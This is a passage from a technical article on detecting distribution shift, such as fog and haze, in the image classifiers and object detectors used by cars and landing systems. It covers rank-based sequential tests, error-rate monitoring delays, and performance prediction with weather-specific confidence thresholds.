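The second row needs a different measure, squared error, because the synthetic labels are the model's own top predictions. Scoring each prediction as right or wrong would always give a synthetic error of zero, which adds no information. Squared error also reflects confidence, so the synthetic error rises when noise makes the model less confident. If the model stays confident while it fails, the synthetic labels help little, and the monitor has to rely on the true labels.

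A method that used no true labels during monitoring raised no alarm in the experiment with the separate network. Such methods depend on assumptions about how well a substitute signal, such as the model's uncertainty, tracks the model's errors. These assumptions are hard to check in the conditions where the monitor matters most.

### Detecting any change in a score

Other sequential tests need no labels during use because they check for any change, harmful or not. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) describes one that stores the scores of n clean images and ranks each new image's score among them. In the paper's photograph test, the score is the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, which is high when the classifier is unsure.

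If conditions haven't changed, the chance that image t has rank j is

(1 + N_j) / (n + t)

where N_j is the number of earlier new images with that rank. Past ranks matter because every comparison uses the same clean images. If those images happen to be unusually easy, even ordinary new images will keep ranking high, and the formula allows for this. The monitor bets against these chances and multiplies its winnings, as in the earlier example. It raises an alarm at a score of 20, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

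The set of clean images stays fixed. Many older tests instead add each new image to the comparison set, so once fog arrives, foggy images soon fill it and start to look normal.

Kuang and Xia tested the 15 standard types of corruption at severity 5. With 20 clean images, the main version of their method had detected the change in 80% of trials after 28 images. With 30 clean images this took 23 images, and with 50 it took 20. These figures combine all 15 types, so they don't show whether fog takes longer to detect than noise.

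Their theory does indicate how the delay should vary with the type and severity of corruption. In the main version, the number of images needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between the score's AUROC and 50%. Detecting a corruption with an AUROC of 60% would then take at least 16 times as many images as detecting one with an AUROC of 90%, so mild haze could take far longer to detect than the strongest fog.

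A small set of clean images also limits what the monitor can detect. Suppose the scores follow a Gaussian distribution and haze shifts them by a quarter of a standard deviation. With 20 clean images, Kuang and Xia's formula gives at most a 30% chance of detecting the haze, even if the monitor runs forever. This limit applies to any test that keeps its false-alarm guarantee for every possible distribution of scores.

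The main advantage of this approach is speed, but an operator who wants alarms only for harmful weather would also get many unwanted ones. The test has no tolerance for small changes, so with enough clean images it will eventually flag haze that slightly raises the classifier's uncertainty without causing errors. It can also raise an alarm when images become easier to classify, because it checks for lower scores as well as higher ones.

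Podkopaev and Ramdas had found a similar problem in older tests that look for any change. Even with a score based on true labels, these tests behaved much the same during slow, harmless drift as during slow, harmful drift.

### Labels, streams and sudden fog

A car driving through fog has no correct labels to check its model's predictions against. Engineers could label some recordings afterwards, which would show whether the model needs retraining for winter but wouldn't warn the car during the drive. Correct labels are easier to get for a landing system, because the aircraft's recorded position and the runway's known location should be enough to calculate the correct bounding box for the runway after each approach.

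Even with immediate labels, the delay could be too long. If a car somehow received one true label per second, a delay of 160 steps would last 2 minutes and 40 seconds. At 100 kilometres per hour, the car would travel more than 4 kilometres in that time and might already have left the fog.

A long period of good weather increases the delay, because the rule uses the average error rate since monitoring began. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% over 10,000 checked images, and then fog raises the rate to 40%. The average passes 15% only after another 2,000 checked images, even with no allowance for uncertainty.

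Tests for any change also take longer to detect a shift that comes after a long run of normal data. In simulations by Kuang and Xia with 1,000 normal values for comparison, a large shift took 11 observations to detect when present from the start, but 113 when it came after 4,000 normal observations.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one remedy, which is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. Data from before the errors increased then no longer delays the alarm, but the guarantee is weaker. Engineers can limit how often false alarms occur on average, but not the chance of ever having one.

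The error-rate tests also assume that the checked images are independent, but consecutive frames from a car are not. One hidden pedestrian could cause 30 errors in a second, and those errors could look like strong evidence of a general decline. Checking frames further apart would reduce this problem but make the test slower.

These tests evaluate a stream of frames as a whole, so they can't identify which frames the model gets wrong. Identifying those frames is the task of single-image failure detection. A car could have a serious accident on its first foggy frame without an unusual rise in the model's average error rate.

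### Judging the harm from current conditions

Two studies from November 2026 avoid waiting for evidence of more errors by measuring in advance how an object detector performs in different conditions. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) describe one such method, DOBI, in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*. They ran a person detector on labelled images with 17 kinds of degradation and recorded, at every confidence threshold, how many people it found and how many false boxes it drew. They then trained a small network to predict these results from the detector's internal features for a single unlabelled image.

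DOBI's predicted precision-recall curves were off by 0.054 on average, compared with 0.128 for a method that always predicted the average curve. An operator could use these predictions to lower the confidence threshold when the detector starts missing people. In 14 of the 18 conditions (17 degradations and clean images), thresholds chosen this way balanced precision and recall better than a fixed threshold chosen for clear images, though fog was a small exception. The training conditions were artificial, and the monitor predicts only how the detector usually performs in such conditions, so it can't show whether the detector has missed someone in a particular image.

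To set the per-weather confidence thresholds in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, the researchers take n labelled images for each kind of weather and measure the miss rate, the average share of objects missed. They choose the highest threshold that satisfies

(n × measured miss rate + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 20%

With 100 images, the measured miss rate must be 19.2% or lower, which leaves a small margin for chance. On real traffic photographs, separate thresholds set this way for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4%. With a single threshold for all four conditions, the miss rate for objects in fog was 25.1%.

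On another dataset, keeping misses within this limit required night-time thresholds so low that the detector drew between 43 and 117 false boxes per image. The system must also know what kind of weather it is in, and the researchers' attempts to recognise this from the camera alone did not reliably separate fog from the other conditions.
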